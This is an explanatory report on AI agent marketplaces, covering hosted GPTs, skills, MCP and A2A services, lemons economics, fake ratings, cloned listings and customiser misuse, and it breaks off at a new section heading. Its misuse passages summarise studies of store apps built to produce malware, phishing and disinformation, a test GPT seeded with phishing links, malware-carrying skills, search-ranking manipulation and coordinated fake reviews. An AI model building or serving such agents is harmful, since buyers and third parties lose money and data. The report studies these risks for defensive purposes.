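# Marketplaces for AI agents: quality, misuse, liability and auditing

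## What is bought and sold in an AI agent marketplace, and who takes part?

An AI agent marketplace is an online catalogue where third parties publish AI agents, or add-ons that give agents new abilities, for others to buy, install, call or adapt. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that can produce text and also take actions for someone, such as sending messages, editing files or paying bills. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, runs one such catalogue, and its guide, *AI agent products*, defines agents as systems that use AI to "reason, plan, and complete tasks on your behalf".

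Most people who publish in these catalogues start with a model trained by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. They add instructions, reference files or connections to other software, and list the result under their own name. Many listings are free, so "marketplace" is a loose term for some of these catalogues.

An invented joinery firm will serve as an example throughout. It has a dozen staff and receives a couple of hundred supplier invoices a month. In a marketplace, the owner finds a third-party agent whose developers nobody at the firm has met. The agent reads each invoice, matches it against the order and prepares a payment for the bookkeeper to approve. It needs access to the firm's email and accounting records, and some access to its bank account.

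### Hosted configurations, installed packages and remote services

The invoice agent could reach the firm in three forms, which differ in what the firm actually receives.

A hosted configuration stays on the servers of the operator, the company or project that runs the marketplace. The best-known kind is the custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up for one purpose. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* lists its components as written instructions, example prompts, uploaded reference files, built-in capabilities such as web search, and links to outside services. User-made characters on Character.AI, a site for conversation with invented personalities, work in much the same way, since a user writes the persona and the company runs it.

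Someone who picks a custom GPT sees a chat window, a description and example prompts, while the instructions and files stay on the operator's side. The publisher cannot read the conversations, but a GPT linked to an outside service may send that service parts of what the user types. OpenAI does not audit or control how such services store or use the data. If the joinery's agent were a custom GPT, supplier bank details could end up on a server that neither the firm nor OpenAI has examined.

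The publisher can edit the GPT after the firm has adopted it, and OpenAI can replace the model beneath it. When OpenAI withdraws a model, it automatically switches GPTs to a similar current one. It retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, in both GPTs and ordinary chats. Business customers had until 3 April to keep using GPT-4o inside custom GPTs, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A post on the company's forum, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), describes a GPT that failed to reuse data it had fetched one turn earlier, a fault its builder could reproduce after the rollout of GPT-5.6. One forum post is weak evidence that the new model caused the fault, but it shows the kind of trouble to expect when the model changes and the publisher's instructions stay the same. A change in an agent's behaviour while its listing stays the same is called drift.

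The buyer of an installed package gets files. The most common kind of package is a skill, a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts, templates or reference documents. Drew's *How OpenClaw Learns New Things* describes a skill as a text prompt with instructions for a task, which an agent might review before it starts. An invoice skill might contain instructions on where to find the due date, how to match a bill with an order and when to stop and ask a person. A plugin is a larger bundle. According to OpenAI's *Plugin architecture*, it can hold skills, a connection to an outside server, or both, and is the unit that people install and share in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding agent.

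Users can see much of what they are getting from ClawHub, the public registry of add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. According to OpenClaw's official overview, *ClawHub*, the registry keeps each package's files, version numbers, change notes, download counts and security-scan summaries, and its public pages let users inspect a package before they install it. For some plugins, OpenClaw also checks the downloaded bytes against a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file, to confirm that they match what the publisher uploaded. ClawHub asks publishers to declare the tools and permissions that a skill needs. However, users can't tell from reading a skill's files exactly how a particular model will follow the text in them, and a script can fetch further material from the internet once it runs.

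Buyers normally get a new version by running an update command, and they can also edit the copy on their own disk. Larger organisations sometimes give up that control for convenience. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes how administrators can import a whole catalogue from the code-hosting site GitHub and have it synchronise daily.

The buyer of a remote service gets only an address and permission to call it. The usual standard for these services is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. The publisher runs a server that lists its tools, such as "find invoice" or "create draft payment", and the inputs each one needs. The buyer's agent then calls those tools over the network. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports more than 110 million MCP downloads a month.

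MCP connects an agent to tools, while Agent2Agent (A2A) connects it to other agents. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, and version 1.0 came out in April 2026 with support from over 150 organisations. A publisher posts an agent card, a short machine-readable file that lists the agent's name, capabilities, address and login method. Another agent can read the card and send work to that address.

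Almost everything about a remote service is hidden from the buyer, including its code, any model it uses and any data it keeps. The publisher can change all of it without sending the buyer anything. OpenAI recommends tool servers to developers partly because a developer can update the server's behaviour independently and observe the requests that reach it. The invoice service the joinery uses might therefore work differently tomorrow, and its publisher can see what the firm sends.

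Real products mix the forms. AWS lists some agents that run on the vendor's machines and others that come in containers, which are sealed software packages that run in the buyer's own AWS environment. An OpenAI plugin for invoices would probably combine a skill with a tool server, and the two follow different rules after publication. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires a new package, with its own checks and review outcome, for any change to a skill. OpenAI scans the tool server daily, and eligible changes go live once they pass automated checks, but new tools wait for approval. The tool server the firm installed could therefore change on any day, while the skill would change rarely.

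### The people involved

*LLM App Store Analysis* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024), an early survey of stores for AI apps, divides participants into store managers, developers and end-users. These three categories are too broad to describe who takes part when an agent handles money.

Suppose the joinery takes its invoice agent from OpenAI's plugin directory. OpenAI is the model provider, because it trains and supplies the model, and also the marketplace operator. The two-person software company that lists the agent is the publisher. A customiser is anyone who changes how an existing model or agent behaves by adding instructions, files, tools or training. The software company was a customiser when it wrote the invoice skill, and the joinery's office manager becomes one by adding a line that tells the agent to skip the order check on bills under €200. The joinery is the deployer, because it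 puts the agent to work on its own affairs, and the bookkeeper who types the requests is the user. A timber supplier whose money goes to the wrong account is an affected third party, who agreed to none of this and may not know that the joinery uses an agent.

One party often holds several roles. OpenAI, for example, publishes plugins in its own directory, including Plugin Creator, its tool for building plugins. Roles can also change hands without anyone making much of a decision. Under OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, when a company removes an employee who owned a custom GPT, ownership passes to a workspace owner, who may never have read its instructions. When a reseller is involved, one purchase can have at least two suppliers. Matt Yanchyshyn, who runs AWS Marketplace, told the trade publication Channel Dive that a reseller may package a software product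 with its own managed services as a single solution.

How much a buyer can learn about a publisher depends on the marketplace. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require publishers to verify their identity and give a support contact. ClawHub lets anyone with a sufficiently old GitHub account upload. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a study of 6,309 skills from ClawHub and a second catalogue called skillsmp, counted 2,392 publishers. The median publisher had one skill in the sample, nineteen had more than twenty, and the largest had 266. The sample excluded both the most popular skills and the unused ones, so it describes the middle of the market. Buyers there who want to judge a publisher by its other products will usually find few or none.

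### From ChatGPT plugins to ClawHub

OpenAI opened an early catalogue of this kind in 2023, with plugins that linked ChatGPT to outside services. These were a different product from today's plugins of the same name. The company presented custom GPTs at its developer conference in November 2023, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI pissed off developers by phasing out plugins* collected complaints from developers who had built plugins. The GPT Store opened in January 2024, and OpenAI discontinued the old plugins that April, according to Coursera's *ChatGPT plugins*.

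Zhao and colleagues put the GPT Store at over 3 million GPTs. The largest independent index they found listed only 801,185 on 1 April 2024, probably because the makers of the other GPTs never made them public. Their survey also covered Poe (run by the question-and-answer site Quora), ByteDance's Coze, and Character.AI, which had more than 200 million visits a month. Several of the smaller stores mainly offered companionship for adults. Few of these products could do anything as consequential as preparing a payment.

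Business software marketplaces followed in 2025. On 16 July AWS (2025) added a section for agents and tools to its existing marketplace, so companies could buy agents through the channel they already used to buy other software. Google Cloud, Microsoft and Salesforce set up their own agent catalogues the same year. Dey and Viradecha contrast the big cloud companies' agent platforms with open networks such as Agentverse, Fetch.ai's hosting service and registry, where anyone may register an agent without permission.

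Skills came next, in a format that Anthropic introduced in October 2025 and other companies' agents adopted. OpenClaw's sudden popularity in the first half of 2026 led to growth in ClawHub, a skill registry. *After the Party* (2026), a study of the registry, found that the number of observable skills nearly doubled in 91 days and that most of the listings visible in June dated from just two months. By the end of the study, the monthly number of new listings was falling from its spring peak. Some of the uploads were malicious. The top 10% of skills accounted for 46.93% of all downloads.

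*Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of research on skill libraries, notes that the standard for admitting skills changed with these registries. Where a library might admit a skill based on a single verifier score, a marketplace relies on a mixture of usefulness to others and moderation, which is much vaguer and easier to game.

### The end of custom GPTs

OpenAI has gone back to plugins. By July 2026 it had moved its ChatGPT apps, which connect the chatbot to services such as Slack, into a plugins section, according to Alpic's *In ChatGPT Codex merge, OpenAI combines apps and plugins*. By mid-August people with personal accounts could no longer create custom GPTs. On 11 September OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* that it planned to retire custom GPTs altogether.

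Creation ended on 26 October for the affected corporate workspaces. Standard retirement is due on 11 December 2026. Workspaces with an approved deferral and those under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, have until 11 February 2027. The schedule has changed before. An earlier version, which the app-building company Pickaxe reproduced, had creation ending on 25 September.

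According to OpenAI's help pages, some accounts may be able to move a GPT's published instructions and knowledge files into a plugin. Pickaxe, describing OpenAI's plan, adds that the instructions become a skill and that connected apps also transfer. Custom actions, which are links to outside services that the publisher defines, do not transfer, and publishers must rebuild them separately. The original GPT becomes read-only after migration.

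New workspace plugins start private, and recipients have to install them. OpenAI tells administrators to test migrated plugins and review how they are shared before the deadline. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum about access after the migration had 112 replies by 18 November.

Someone who built an invoice assistant as a custom GPT should be able to keep its written know-how. If the assistant used a custom action to connect to the accounting system, they will lose that connection, which is what allowed the assistant to act. The product also changes from a hosted configuration to a package whose skills a user can review before installing. Much of the earlier research on agent stores studied custom GPTs, and its findings apply best where the mechanism is the same, such as when a stranger's instructions steer a model that someone else trained.

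### Size and payment

Listing counts are hard to compare across marketplaces because the listings are different kinds of things. A dataset on AlphaNeural holds 26,502 ClawHub skills collected up to 18 March 2026, while the undated promotional text on Product Hunt's *ClawHub* page gives more than 52,700 tools and 12 million downloads. Yanchyshyn put AWS Marketplace at over 2,700 agent listings early in 2026, and Agentverse had over 36,000 registered agents at about the same time. A ClawHub entry may be a page of text written in an afternoon, an AWS entry is usually a vendor's commercial product, and an Agentverse registration is an address that may or may not attract customers.

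Payment varies just as much. Hugging Face's older copy of OpenClaw's guide, *ClawHub*, describes the registry as free, with every skill open for reuse. AWS introduced contract-based and usage-based pricing for agents in containers in October 2025 (AWS, 2025). Some AWS sellers charge for results instead, and others add agents to existing software and raise the renewal price. Yanchyshyn described their pricing as "all over the map right now". Agentverse has a protocol that lets agents charge for services and pay one another, in ordinary money through the payment company Stripe or in digital currencies.

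OpenAI's directory is stricter and lets plugins sell only physical goods. OpenAI's *Checkout API reference* recommends sending buyers to the developer's own site to pay. Plugins may not sell subscriptions or other digital services, though customers can sign in to an account they already pay for. The maker of the invoice agent would therefore have to sell its subscription elsewhere, and the joinery would contract with it outside the marketplace. OpenAI takes a similar position in OpenAI Marketplace, a separate programme for large customers that it announced in beta on 29 September 2026. Customers can put part of their spending commitment with OpenAI towards a partner's software, but they contract with the partner, which invoices them.

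The plugin guidelines also bar the "execution of money transfers, crypto transfers, or investment trades". They seem to allow an agent to prepare a payment for a human to approve, but not to send the money itself. Some publishers evidently have permission that the general rules do not mention. On a help page about a plugin from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, OpenAI warns users that disconnecting the plugin "does not cancel a submitted trade".

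### Four problems for the joinery

The owner of the joinery faces the problem of unknown quality when she decides whether to use the agent. She cannot tell from the description and download count in the listing whether it misreads one invoice in ten or one in ten thousand.

Misuse is a separate worry. An agent that reads invoices accurately could also copy the bank details in them or swap one account number for another, either because its publisher built it to do so or because a customiser later altered it.

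Liability is also an issue, because if the agent prepares a payment to a forged account and the bookkeeper approves it, someone has to bear the loss. Those who might bear it include the firm, the publisher, the operator, the model provider and the supplier who is still waiting for the money.

The last problem is auditing an agent when it changes hands. The publisher will have run any tests on its own set-up, with one model and one set of instructions. The joinery will run the agent on its own records, with the office manager's added instruction about small bills and whatever model OpenAI is supplying that month, so somebody has to work out whether the old test results still apply.

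## Can buyers tell a reliable agent from an unreliable one?

The publisher of the joinery's invoice agent may know its error rate, or at least knows how much testing went into it, while the joinery's owner can judge it only by the listing. Economists call this asymmetric information, and George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* is their standard account of how it affects a market. The seller of a used car knows whether it is a lemon, American slang for a bad car, but the buyer does not. Buyers therefore offer what an average car is worth, owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the average car on sale gets worse.

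### The lemons model with agents

Suppose a reliable invoice agent is worth 100 to a buyer and costs its publisher 70 to supply, including testing, support and fees for the underlying model. An unreliable one is worth 20 and costs 10. Each is worth more than it costs, so both would sell if buyers could tell them apart.

Now suppose buyers can't tell, and half the agents are reliable. An agent picked at random is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60, so buyers offer 60. A reliable publisher loses 10 on every sale at that price and leaves the market. Buyers then offer at most 20, and only unreliable agents are sold. The gain of 30 on each reliable agent is lost, although both sides wanted the trade.

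If the reliable share is q, buyers offer 20 + 80q. Reliable publishers stay only if the offer is at least 70, which requires q to be at least 62.5%. A market just above this threshold is still fragile. With 70% reliable agents, the price is 76, so a reliable publisher makes 6 per sale and an unreliable one makes 66. This gives publishers a strong incentive to add unreliable agents, and each one lowers the reliable share towards 62.5%.

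With many grades of quality, the decline happens in steps. *The Market for Lemons and the Regulator's Signalling Problem* (Long, 2023) models a market where car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and sellers value each car at a fixed fraction of its worth to buyers. If that fraction is 0.8, buyers first offer 0.5, the average quality, and sellers with cars better than 0.625 withdraw. The remaining cars average about 0.31, so buyers lower their offer to that and sellers with cars above 0.39 withdraw too. This continues until only worthless cars are left.

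Many agent listings are free, so their price can't fall. For these listings, the argument applies to publishers' effort instead. A publisher has little reason to pay for testing if a well-tested agent attracts no more users than a carelessly made one.

### What an agent's advertisement leaves out

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies the model most fully to agents, focusing on open networks in which agents find and hire other agents. Its analysis consists of proofs and a toy simulation whose reliability figures Mittal chose, and it includes no measurements of real agents.

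Mittal separates an agent's true reliability from its advertised capability. True reliability is the probability that the agent's result on a class of task is correct, and it may vary with the input, for instance falling on long documents. Advertised capability is nearly binary, since a skill is either listed or not. Callers see only the advertisement, and a careless publisher can write the same one as a careful publisher.

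The most important failure here is what Mittal calls "confident-wrong", a fluent, well-formed, incorrect answer with no sign of doubt. Unlike a crash or a timeout, it isn't obvious to whoever made the request. In Mittal's example, an agent running on a small, cheap model summarises the indemnity clauses of a contract and mixes up which party indemnifies which. The summary reads well, so the agent that asked for it puts it straight into the final document. Taking a majority vote among several agents helps less than one might hope, because agents with similar training tend to fail on the same inputs.

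The descriptions of tools and agents in MCP and A2A have no field for how often the result is correct, what evidence supports that claim, or when the claim expires. Mittal traces the omission to older distributed systems, whose designers could assume that a component did what it advertised.

Measurements of live servers are consistent with this. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) examined 2,766 tools on 195 working servers and found no fatal error in the machine-readable descriptions of how to call them. MCP also has optional fields for stating whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it, but publishers had left all of these blank for 58.8% of the tools. A new optional field for reliability could easily be left blank too, and a publisher who filled it in could invent the number.

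Mittal's main result is that honest advertising pays when c, the cost of sustaining an overclaim, is greater than g, the amount an unreliable publisher gains by passing as a reliable one. The cost c includes getting through buyers' tests and the business lost on being found out. In the example above, buyers who could recognise quality would pay up to 100 for a reliable agent and 20 for an unreliable one, so g is 80 per sale. The result assumes that a reliable publisher can prove its quality at no cost. Proof usually costs something, and in the example the reliable publisher can spend at most 30 per sale on it, because that is its whole margin.

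Reputation is one way to raise c. Mittal estimates the future income an overclaimer would lose at roughly δ/(1 − δ) × p × g, where p is the chance of being caught in each period and δ is how much the publisher values next period's income relative to this period's. With δ at 0.95 and a 5% chance of being caught, the loss is 0.95g, slightly too little to deter overclaiming. At 10% it is 1.9g, which is more than enough. Signed test results from third parties, forfeitable bonds and public logs could also raise c. All of these depend on publishers keeping the same identity, because a publisher who can return under a new name loses very little.

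Hidden errors also add up when agents delegate to one another. In a chain of three agents that are each right 85% of the time, the final result is right about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85) if the agents fail independently and any one error spoils the result. A check that catches half the errors at each step raises that to about 79%. Without that check, the chain would be right 85% of the time if the agents all failed on the same inputs, and 55% of the time if their failures never coincided. A buyer who knows each agent's reliability but not how their errors overlap can only tell that the chain's reliability is between 55% and 85%.

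### An experiment with human buyers

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people choose when some of the AI systems on offer are low-quality "lemons". Each of the 330 online participants made thirty yes-or-no decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could answer alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, about ten US cents, and participants learned immediately whether the answer was right.

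Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. The experimenters assigned fifty people to each of six groups, which differed in the number of lemons (three, six or nine out of ten systems) and in what participants could see. With no disclosure, they saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons, much as a product can do well on a benchmark and badly in use. A comparison group of thirty more people had nine lemons and full disclosure. They saw both the accuracy score and the quality of the data behind each system, so they could identify the good one with certainty.

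The design fixes the chance that someone who delegates gets a correct answer. Based on earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues assumed that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Choosing blind | Choosing one with a high accuracy score | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | not tested |
| 6 | 45.0% | 65.0% | not tested |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 90.0% |

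When six of the agents are lemons, delegating is worthwhile only if the buyer has the accuracy score, and when nine are lemons, it is a mistake even with the score.

Participants who saw only names learned little in thirty rounds. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three, so they delegated too little, and underestimated it when there were six or nine, so they delegated too much. Partial disclosure had no detectable effect on how often people delegated, but it helped them choose better systems. Their earnings per ten decisions rose by 36 coins with three lemons and 24 with six, or roughly one extra correct answer in each case. With nine lemons the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance.

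Participants with full disclosure earned 91 more coins per ten decisions than participants with no disclosure in the same market, equivalent to about three more correct answers. Yet those with full disclosure delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, though they could have delegated all of them to a system that was right 90% of the time. Delegating too little cost them 147 coins each on average.

Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants may have held back because of overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust of AI, but the experiment did not separate these explanations. Risk aversion could also have played a part, though participants' stated attitudes to risk did not predict delegation across the study as a whole. People who said they were familiar with a task delegated less. If the joinery's bookkeeper behaves the same way, she may keep checking every invoice by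 hand even after seeing good evidence that the agent is better at it than she is. The publisher who paid for that evidence would then gain less from it than the model predicts.

The experiment had no real sellers or changing prices, so it can't show whether good publishers leave. The pool of systems also changed after every decision, so no one could find a good system and stay with it. On the other hand, real buyers seldom learn immediately whether an answer was right, and a system that is wrong 85% of the time is much easier to detect than an agent that misreads one invoice in fifty.

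### Ratings and false identities

Ratings should let buyers learn from one another's mistakes. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested this in a simulated used-car market where twelve sellers and twelve buyers, all AI agents, traded for fifty rounds. In some runs, one dishonest seller controlled three, six or nine of the twelve seller identities and used all of them to pass off poor cars as better ones. Buyers voted on each purchase, and each identity's reputation was the share of positive votes among its last ten. When the reputation of one of the dishonest seller's identities fell below 0.3, the seller replaced it with a new identity, which started at 0.8.

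Honest sellers' scores stayed near 1.0 while those of the false identities sank to between 0.4 and 0.5, but the buyers did not use the difference systematically. With nine false identities, fraud took 10% to 17% of revenue, well below three-quarters, so the buyers did limit their losses. They did so partly by buying less. Bids fell from about ten per round with three false identities to six with nine, and honest sellers lost trade as a result, much as Akerlof's model would predict.

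A buyer who refused to deal with anyone scoring below 0.7 would avoid false identities whose scores had fallen, but could still be cheated by new ones, which start at 0.8. Starting newcomers at a lower score would close that gap but put honest newcomers at a disadvantage. Karten and colleagues also instructed buyers to compare the price with the claimed quality and check the seller's score. With six false identities, this cut fraud's share of revenue by about 30%.

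Ratings on a real agent registry look unreliable. ERC-8004, launched in January 2026, is a standard for listing and rating agents on public blockchains. An agent's owner can't rate it, but any other account can, even without having used it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May. Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings, depending on the blockchain, came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task.

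The scores are also very easy to manipulate. The standard sets no common scale, and its built-in summary is a plain average, so one extreme rating can outweigh all the others. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Even if ratings were limited to between 0 and 100, one extra rating of 100 would lift the typical agent above 90. The median cost of submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

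Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as coordinated because their accounts received their first funds from a shared source. This evidence is circumstantial, but the largest groups also moved through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and tags. Without the flagged ratings, 87% of the rated agents on Base, which had the most rating activity of the three blockchains, would have no ratings. ERC-8004's designers warned against using raw averages but left the filtering to services that mostly don't exist yet. A marketplace that accepts ratings only from paying customers would be harder to cheat, but buyers could still give five stars to a confident but wrong answer if they didn't notice the error.

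### Downloads, search position and expert names

Listings show usage counts more often than any other figure, but marketplaces count different things. *Beyond Maliciousness* notes that skillsmp shows stars and ClawHub shows downloads, so a buyer can't compare popularity across the two. Many listings also have very low counts. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes earlier research that found most MCP projects had fewer than ten stars on GitHub.

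A download doesn't mean that anyone used the skill. The ClawHub page for Jeff's *Clawhub Skills Stats* showed 396 downloads and one installation. A security researcher uploaded another skill as a demonstration, and a copy of its page, *What would Elon do*, shows 4,501 downloads and 3 installations. ClawKit's *What Would Elon Do?* reproduces that skill's description, which warns that "Download counts can be trivially inflated". These are only two anecdotes, one of them staged to make this point, and automated crawlers could explain some of the gap in ordinary listings.

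Faked popularity matters because it leads to installations. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that people and automated installers both favour highly ranked skills, and that an agent choosing its own skills goes by how well the description matches the task. A publisher can tailor the description to improve that match. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) tested this with a ranking formula modelled on ClawHub's, which combines matches on wording and meaning with a bonus for downloads. Small additions to a skill's text put it ahead of the comparison skill in 74% of cases. The bonus grows only with the logarithm of the download count, so a better match can outweigh a large number of downloads.

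Popularity may, however, filter out some dangerous skills. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the hundred most popular skills on a catalogue called Skills.sh had almost no critical security findings, compared with up to 10.9% across ClawHub. This compares the most popular skills in one catalogue with all the skills in another. It also covers only security, and a safe skill can still make mistakes such as misreading due dates.

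Some catalogues publish their own quality scores. SkillHub, for example, rates skills on six dimensions. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that most of the reasons recorded for poor ratings among SkillHub's software-engineering skills concerned open-ended work with no limit on running time or cost. These ratings can warn buyers about the risk of high costs, but they don't give an error rate.

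Names can mislead as well. For *Expertise Fog on the GPT Store*, Wolfe and Hiniker searched OpenAI's store in February 2024 for legal, medical and financial GPTs. The top legal result was billed as "your personal AI lawyer" and had more than 10,000 conversations. A financial one was advertised as having twenty years of experience. The pages gave no evidence that these GPTs knew more than ordinary ChatGPT, or that their advice was bad. Wolfe and Hiniker could not judge the advice, as they are not lawyers, doctors or financial advisers. Most customers can't judge it either, since people who can check legal advice have less need to buy it. Custom GPTs are being phased out, but a plugin or skill can have the same kind of name.

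### Copied and dead listings

A buyer comparing ten invoice skills may be looking at four distinct skills and six copies. For *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a detector that compares the metadata, prose and code of skills separately, so it can recognise a copy after someone has rewritten one part. It found at least one clone for 66.8% of 137,470 skills, and 95.3% of the matching pairs had different authors. Merging the clones would leave 56,043 distinct skills.

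Other counts depend heavily on what the researchers treat as a copy. *Agent Skills* (2026) compared only names and found that 46.3% of skills shared one with another listing. *SkillCenter* (2026) looked for nearly identical text and found it in 11.5% of skills overall and about 5% of those on ClawHub, though one presentation skill appeared in 41 repositories. Afsar found no nearly identical tool descriptions from different authors among MCP servers, but comparing descriptions would miss copied code with a rewritten description. Outright copying therefore seems fairly uncommon on ClawHub, while adapting other people's skills is very common in the wider pool.

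People have been copying apps in these markets since at least 2024, when *LLM App Squatting and Cloning* (Xie, Hou and colleagues) found 9,575 cloned apps in six stores, including the GPT Store, and 3,509 with names that imitated other apps.

A copy of a good skill works as well as the original at first, but it may miss later corrections. Zhu and colleagues found that in groups of clones with matching names, 67% of skills had a more complete variant elsewhere. Copying also gives publishers less reason to invest in quality, because after they have carefully tested a skill, someone else can quickly republish the same text under another name.

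Many listings don't work. Afsar picked 400 MCP servers at random from those that run on the user's own machine and tried each one once, without making repairs or supplying passwords. Only 48.8% started and responded, 37.5% failed to start or respond properly, and most of the rest needed login details. The success rate was 66.7% in a hand-picked set of 24, so studies of well-known servers overstate how many listings work. A year earlier, *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) had classified 49.1% of 17,630 marketplace entries as valid. *Context Matters* (2026) found that marketplaces still listed 21,800 skills that had disappeared from their repositories. Dead listings waste buyers' time but do little other harm, because the failure is obvious.

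### How well the used-car comparison fits

No study has yet shown reliable publishers leaving an agent marketplace because buyers couldn't tell them from unreliable ones. There are reasons to think this problem is milder for agents than for used cars.

The free trial is the best of these. The joinery can run an agent on last month's 200 invoices, which the bookkeeper has already processed correctly, and compare the results. An agent that misreads one invoice in ten has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of processing all 200 correctly. The chance is 13% for an agent that misreads one in a hundred, and 82% for one that misreads one in a thousand. A clean result therefore rules out terrible agents, but the owner still can't tell a good one from an excellent one. The owner also learns little about how the agent handles rare cases, such as forged invoices, unless someone adds a few to the trial.

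Repeat purchases also help. A monthly subscription gives the publisher a reason to keep the joinery satisfied, and the joinery will find out about many errors before the next renewal, because suppliers who haven't been paid will call. This works less well where most publishers have only one product and could start again under another name.

Refunds penalise sellers of bad agents only if buyers notice the fault and claim their money back. Suppose the unreliable agent from the earlier example sells for 100 with a money-back guarantee and costs 10 to supply. The guarantee removes the seller's profit only if at least nine in ten buyers claim a refund. A free skill has no price to refund, and refunding a subscription fee doesn't recover a payment the agent sent to the wrong account.

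But buyers have more trouble judging an agent when its outputs are hard to check. Someone who buys a used car can take it to a mechanic, and will learn a good deal about it from a few months of driving. Someone who buys legal summaries may never find out which ones were wrong. The agent's publisher may not know either, whereas Akerlof's sellers know what they are selling. Mittal describes confident but wrong answers as honest reports of mistaken beliefs, and a publisher who has tested an agent on only a few easy cases may sincerely overrate it. More testing might fix that, but making publishers more honest would not.

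Unlike used cars, agents can also change overnight. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 MCP servers for 89 days and found that only 8.6% changed their descriptions. The study doesn't show how many changed their behaviour, but it means that buyers will rarely learn of a change from the listing. Unannounced changes are easiest to make in remote services, which are becoming more common. Afsar found that the share of registered servers available only as remote services rose from 42.6% to 49.7% between 14 July and 22 August 2026.

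A trial in March is therefore weak evidence of how the same agent will perform in June. The joinery can check for changes fairly cheaply by keeping its 200 old invoices and rerunning them every month. The buyer of a legal agent can also repeat an old test, but would need to pay a lawyer to judge any answers that had changed.

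## How do customisers misuse agents, and does customising make a model less safe?

Even if the joinery's owner finds an accurate agent, the people who adapt it may cause problems. A customiser may want an agent to do something the marketplace forbids, or may loosen its safeguards without noticing. The firm's office manager loosened one when she tried to save time by telling the invoice agent to skip the order check on bills under €200. A forged bill for €190 would now go through one fewer check.

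Customisers cause four kinds of problem, which call for different remedies. Some deliberately build agents that break the marketplace's rules. Some advertise expertise that their agent lacks, and some collect more data than they disclose. Others write harmless instructions that happen to make the model less likely to refuse a bad request. Most of the measurements below come from custom GPTs and similar chatbots, which could usually do little beyond generating replies.

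### Agents built to break the rules

Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024) spent five months collecting 786,036 user-built apps from six stores for *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*. To find apps with what they call malicious intent, they needed the apps' instructions, which most publishers keep hidden. They obtained instructions for 57,317 apps, using reverse engineering for those in the GPT Store.

A small language model then scored each app's instructions in fourteen categories, such as sexual content, violence and gambling. A second detector searched the instructions for words from a dictionary of 31,783 words in eight languages. An app counted as malicious if its scores added up to at least 0.6 and its instructions contained at least two words from the dictionary.

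| Store | Apps collected | Apps with instructions obtained | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Store | 663,119 | 22,961 | 3.19% |
| FlowGPT | 34,345 | 24,983 | 54.28% |
| Poe | 16,544 | 6,063 | 20.32% |
| Character.AI | 7,050 | 1,819 | 25.78% |
| Coze | 51,918 | 1,491 | 0% |
| Cici | 13,060 | 0 | nothing to examine |

Coze's zero mostly reflects missing data. Fewer than 3% of its apps had public instructions, and developers who write harmful instructions have good reason to keep them private. The Character.AI figure is too high, because Hou and colleagues found those characters by searching for 232 keywords from their dictionary of toxic words.

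"Malicious intent" is also a strong term for what the detectors found. The most common dictionary words in the instructions were "violent", "intimate", "violence" and "explicit", and the top fifteen included "love", "fight" and "power". Most of the flagged apps were probably sexual or violent role-play, which may break a store's rules without attacking the user. Instructions that forbid violent or explicit content could also match the dictionary, although the language model should have cleared some of these.

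A narrower test gives a better idea of how many apps could help an attacker. Hou and colleagues took the 31,494 apps that either detector had flagged, searched them for words connected with five kinds of attack, and tested the matches. They found that 616, about 2% of the flagged apps, could produce working results: 198 for malware, 172 for flooding a server with traffic, 171 for disinformation, 47 for data theft and 28 for phishing. The test does not show how much of this the underlying models would have done without customisation.

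Buyers could rarely have spotted these apps from their listings. The researchers compared descriptions with instructions for 42,892 apps and found that 35% matched poorly, usually because details were missing or inaccurate, which looks more like carelessness than deceit. But the instructions for one FlowGPT app billed as "the most secure AI source" contained code for viruses. The author's reputation was little help either. Security scanners had flagged the web domains of 677 authors, but only 2.5% of those authors' apps showed malicious intent.

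The stores removed few apps for breaking rules. Hou and colleagues attribute 132 of the 5,462 disappearances during the five months to probable policy violations. They also managed to publish a task manager in the GPT Store whose reference files were full of phishing addresses, and deleted it after the experiment.

This kind of concealment is harder with skills, because a buyer can read a skill's instructions before installing it. But a skill can carry working malware, which a hosted chatbot could not install on anyone's computer.

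### Agents that claim to be experts

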